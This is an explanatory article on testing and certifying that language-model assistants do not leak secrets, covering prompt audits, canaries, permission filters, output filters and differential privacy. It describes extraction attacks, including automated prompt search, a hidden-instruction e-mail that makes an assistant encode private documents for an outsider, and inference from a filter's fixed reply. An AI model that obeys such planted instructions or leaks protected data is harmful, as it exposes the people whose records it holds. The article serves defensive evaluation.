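Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study the difference between finding a leak and certifying that none exists. They fix the set of allowed prompts, the rule by which the model chooses its words, and a program that decides which outputs count as leaks. They also limit the length of prompts and outputs, but the number of possible prompts can still be enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

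The theory assumes that the certifier has a complete description of the model and wants a method that works for every model. In the simplest case, the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so anyone who has a leaking prompt can prove the leak by running it. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, so unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs covers every safe model.

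The proof uses a hypothetical model that reveals its secret only when the prompt solves a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the prompt specifies which letters are true. Certifying that this model does not leak therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Certification becomes even harder if the model chooses words at random and the firm accepts a small chance of a leak, say 1% per prompt. For each prompt, the certifier has to work out what share of the random choices lead to a leak. The problem is then co-NP^PP-complete for any fixed limit on that chance between 0 and 1, where PP refers to the counting step. If all the randomness is in one final draw from a table of probabilities that a computer can calculate efficiently, the counting step disappears. But in longer answers, each randomly chosen word affects the words that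 follow.

Some models are easier to certify. Language models use attention, which lets the calculation for one word draw on other words in the prompt. Feng and Stiller give a fast method for certifying simplified models whose early layers use only short stretches of neighbouring words, after which a single attention unit combines the whole prompt. The method requires exact arithmetic, fixed responses and a choice between two outputs. With two layers that each use the whole prompt, certification is co-NP-complete again.

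These results concern the worst case and idealised models, so they don't show that certifying a particular assistant is impossible. But a firm that uses a model on a provider's servers usually has no description of the model to analyse and can only send prompts. Feng and Stiller show that a method that sees only the responses and is always right must try every prompt in the set before declaring it safe, because the last prompt may still leak data even if all the others have failed.

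### An audit of every prompt

Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited audit misses. They invented 16-character secret codes, each belonging to a named project, and trained open models to know the codes but refuse requests for them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight versions of each of four parts: the role of the person asking, the request, the form of the answer and the circumstances. The main audit tested eight secrets in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B at each of three levels of refusal training, for a total of 48 targets. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers did not vary by chance.

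When the researchers sent the prompts one at a time, at least one caused a leak in 30 of the 48 targets. The number of prompts that worked on each of those 30 ranged from 1 to 722. From the full results, the researchers calculated that a random selection of 256 prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of the 30 leaking targets. Most of these misses come from 13 targets with seven or fewer leaking prompts.

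| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

After 256 prompts without a leak, the 95% upper limit would still allow 46 leaking prompts in the set, or 1.1%.

One selection method used earlier results by favouring prompts that shared parts with those that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of a target's leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random selection. But it missed all the leaks on about 43% of the leaking targets, no better than random selection, because it had no leaks to guide its choices until it found the first one.

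In a separate experiment, an automated search rewrote prompts and kept those that revealed the longest piece of the secret. It ran on 423 pairings of a secret with a model version. The average share of secrets it failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 attempts to 51% after 256. A real attacker would probably do worse with the same method, because the search scored each response by comparing it with the secret, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

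Thirty of the search's targets also had a complete check of all 4,096 prompts. The search had failed on 15 of these targets, but the complete check found leaking prompts for ten of them. For one target, the search extracted a secret that the model had not leaked in response to any of the 4,096 prompts sent one at a time, so even a complete check covers only the prompts on its list.

It also covers only the conditions of the run. When Feng and Stiller sent the same prompts in groups of eight, 31 targets leaked instead of 30. Of the 2,658 target-prompt pairs that leaked in either run, 342 leaked in only one. A second run with single prompts in the same order reproduced every response exactly. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but grouping can change how a computer rounds its calculations, which may be enough to change a close choice between two words. The engineering firm can't normally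 control how its provider groups requests, so a complete check of a hosted model would be weaker evidence than a complete check of a model running on the firm's own computers.

These secrets were in the models' weights, so the percentages don't apply to retrieved documents. The sampling calculation still applies, because it holds for any fixed list of prompts with fixed results. With retrieval, the firm also doesn't have to predict how the model would respond to the letter about a colleague's illness if it can show that the search never fetches that letter for an ordinary employee's account.

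### A canary test for the knowledge base

The firm can plant invented secrets, known as canaries, in its own documents. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests methods for protecting examples in a prompt, uses three kinds: random hexadecimal strings, rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". A random string, like the payroll number, may drop out of a summary, but a false fact is easier to recognise after a paraphrase.

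*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to plant facts as well as strings. A filter that blocks runs of eight words copied from the documents reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could adapt three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from an assistant built on Qwen3-8B.

A suitable canary for the firm would be a letter granting a fictitious employee leave until 17 November to train as a beekeeper, with a random payroll number. The letter should resemble real ones, because the search would rarely match a page of random characters to a question. Someone in the personnel office should upload it in the usual way, so that it gets the same chunking and permission labels as a real letter.

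The tester should plant a canary in every folder that has its own permissions. Suppose the firm has 200 such folders and three have the wrong permissions. If the tester plants canaries in 20 folders chosen at random, the test will miss all three faulty folders 73% of the time. Planting a canary in every folder could expose all three, provided that the tester uses accounts that wrongly have access to them.

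A personnel officer, who is allowed to read the letter, should ask each question first. If she can't get the canary, an ordinary employee's failure to get it is no evidence that the letter is protected. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with this problem, in which an attack on clinical notes recovered almost nothing from an unprotected system because the attack tool handled medical text poorly. The tester should then repeat each question from an ordinary employee's account and from the account of someone who has just left the personnel office. The questions must not contain the planted facts, since the assistant could repeat them from the question.

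The firm also needs a log to confirm what the search did. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, lists the minimum evidence to record for each retrieval: the query, the user's identity, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the documents. With such a log, the tester can interpret the results as follows.

| Personnel officer | Ordinary employee | Conclusion |
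|---|---|---|
| Search finds the letter | Permission check excludes it | The check worked for this request |
| Search doesn't find it | Search doesn't find it | The question tested nothing, so rewrite it |
| Search finds it | Letter reaches the model, but the response doesn't disclose it | The check failed, and only the model prevented a leak |
| Search finds it | Response discloses it | The assistant leaked |

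A test that finds no leak covers only the canaries, accounts and questions it used, and the documents and settings in place that day. If the log shows that a folder's permission rule excluded the letter, the same rule should exclude it for other questions from that account. A refusal by the model doesn't give that assurance, and neither result covers a real letter filed in the wrong folder.

Canaries can also help detect extraction during daily use. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds random tokens to the retrieved text. An ordinary answer should not include them, so their appearance suggests that someone is extracting the documents.

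### Controls that cover every prompt

A test covers a limited number of prompts, but a control built into the assistant can cover every possible prompt if its assumptions hold. The table compares three such controls.

| Control | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filter in the search | Forbidden chunks never reach the model | Permissions are correct and current, and every request passes through the filter | Copies in open folders, cached answers |
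| Output filter | No user receives a response that the filter recognises as a leak | The filter checks every answer and tool call | Paraphrases, hints and anything else it doesn't recognise |
| Differentially private retrieval | One document can change the probability of any response only by a limited factor | Every answer uses the private method and stays within its budget | Facts that appear in many documents, and single documents if the factor is large |

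A permission filter can't protect a document that was in the model's training data or appeared earlier in the conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to keep forbidden chunks out. Metadata filtering stores permission labels with each chunk and applies them during the search. According to the book, this is adequate if the firm can vouch for the labels, but a policy change may require relabeling many chunks. Separate stores give strong protection for the most sensitive documents but require duplicate copies. Post-retrieval filtering searches everything and then drops what the user isn't allowed to see. This is insufficient on its own, according to the book, because a single failure lets the chunk through to the model.

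Filtering after the search may also reveal that a document exists. In the parental leave example, the search fetches two chunks, the handbook passage and the letter. If the filter then removes the letter, the model gets only one chunk, but it would have gotten two if the letter didn't exist. An employee who compares answers to similar questions might notice the difference. The assistant can avoid this by applying the filter before the search chooses its two chunks.

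Even a perfect filter can enforce outdated permissions. If the index copies permissions once a night, someone who leaves the personnel office at noon can still read its letters until the next copy. Deleted documents may also remain in the index. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which their vectors stayed in a common type of index until someone rebuilt it. An attacker with access to the stored vectors could partly reconstruct the text, but someone who can only ask the assistant questions could not.

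A shared cache can also bypass the filter. Some assistants save answers and reuse them for similar questions. If the answer given to the personnel officer about the letter goes into a cache that ignores permissions, the next employee to ask about the letter may get that answer without any search.

Checking only the permissions of the person who asks may not be enough either. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an attack in which Bob sends Alice an e-mail with hidden instructions. Her assistant drafts a reply using documents that only she may read and hides their content in wording that Bob can decode. A filter that checks only Alice's permissions would allow this, so the paper argues that the search should return only documents that everyone involved may read.

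*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues for an additional permission check that also considers the purpose of the question before retrieved text reaches the model. This could catch misuse that fixed roles allow. But if a language model makes the decision, it will sometimes be wrong, so the firm can't treat the check as a guarantee. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to enforce roles, reached 85% accuracy on invented roles, and the paper acknowledges that the system is not yet good enough to deploy.

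Feng and Stiller point out that an output filter can give a guarantee without anyone analyzing the model. The filter runs a leak detector on every response and replaces any it flags with a fixed harmless sentence, so no prompt can make the assistant return a response that the detector would flag. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks the detector misses, such as the hidden facts that got past the filter Liu and colleagues tested.

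The fixed replacement sentence can itself reveal information. An employee could tell the assistant to quote the letter if it mentions an illness and to answer "no" otherwise. If she gets the replacement sentence instead of "no", she can infer that the letter mentions an illness.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval-augmented assistants. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the papers that mainly measured copied or closely paraphrased text, but in 4% of those that mainly measured whether a system blocks forbidden documents. This fits the argument for stopping forbidden documents before they reach the model, but the comparison is unfair because few of the papers tested adaptive attackers.

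**Differentially private retrieval.** Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the responses. Take two knowledge bases that are identical except that one also contains the letter. For any set of possible responses, in its simplest form it requires

P(response with the letter) ≤ e^*ε* × P(response without the letter)

and the same with the two knowledge bases swapped. A smaller *ε* gives more protection. Suppose a response that mentions the colleague's illness would have a one-in-a-million chance without the letter. With *ε* = 1, its chance with the letter is at most about three in a million. With *ε* = 10, the limit is 2.2%.

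The guarantee weakens with every answer, because each can reveal a little more. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simply adding up the privacy loss from every query could require an *ε* of about 1,000 before the answers were reasonably useful. Its method instead gives each document a separate limit on privacy loss, and a query counts toward that limit only when the document is similar enough to the question. Once a document reaches its limit, later searches exclude it. With this method, three small models answered hundreds of questions with a total *ε* of about 10.

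An *ε* of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, as the example of the letter shows. Wu and colleagues report that their method defended well against a strong membership inference attack, but that evidence comes from a test, not from the proof. The proof also assumes that attackers can't reach the documents directly and that nobody trained the model on them.

The method would also be awkward for the engineering firm. If each use of a document used up 2 units of a budget of 10, the handbook's passage on parental leave would be unavailable after five questions. The firm could leave its public documents outside the scheme, but differential privacy would still protect the letter from everyone, including the personnel officer. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) recommends the approach for questions that many people's records bear on, so that no one person's record has much effect on the answer. It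 could suit a question about common causes of delay in the firm's projects, but not one about when a particular colleague will return.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes extracting keywords from the retrieved documents under differential privacy and using them to answer the question. With any method, a guarantee for single documents is weaker for a fact that appears in several. If three documents mention the illness, the limit for removing all three is e^(3*ε*). When *ε* is 1, that is about 20, compared with 2.7 for removing one document.

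### Testing the controls

A design argument shows what a control does if the firm has installed it correctly and every assumption holds. Probes can find mistakes in the installed version, such as an unfiltered second search route or an account with more rights than anyone intended.

The firm can test its permission filter without using the language model. A script can search for each document by its own text, once from each permission group, and compare the results with the official permission list. With 5,000 documents and 12 groups, this takes 60,000 searches. The obstacles Feng and Stiller describe don't apply, and a complete check is possible, because the number of combinations is small and the filter's decision doesn't depend on the wording of the question. The check can't find errors in the official list, though. If someone gave the whole firm access to the letter by mistake, the search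 results would still match the list.

Other probes should target the assumptions most likely to fail:

- **Changed permissions:** remove an employee's access and repeat a question from her account until the assistant stops using the document.
- **Deleted documents:** delete a canary and search for it again.
- **Shared caches:** ask a question as the personnel officer and then immediately as an ordinary employee.
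- **Several participants:** ask in a conversation where only one person may read the canary.

The tester can feed translations, summaries and encoded copies of the letter into an output filter without waiting for the model to produce them. Attackers who know how the filter works should then try to get around it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers and found that few defences had faced such attackers. It recommends testing each control separately against someone who knows everything about it except its secrets, such as keys. Otherwise one control can hide a fault in another. For example, if the permission filter removes every forbidden letter, the output filter may be broken without anyone noticing. The firm should therefore also test the output filter on a copy of the assistant with the permission filter switched off.

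Probes can also disprove a claim of differential privacy. *ContextLeak* uses canaries for this kind of audit. Suppose a planted fact appears in 30% of responses when its document is in the knowledge base and in 1% when it isn't. Under the simple form of the guarantee, *ε* must then be at least ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4. If the vendor promised an *ε* of 1 and the difference is too large to be chance, the implementation must be faulty. A smaller difference wouldn't confirm the promise, because another canary or question might produce a larger one.

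In the engineering firm's invented run, the permission check failed for eight document prompts, each of which put a protected chunk into the model's input, although only three prompts led to flagged responses. A stricter instruction to the model might stop some of the leaks, but correcting the permission check would keep the protected chunks from the model in all eight cases.
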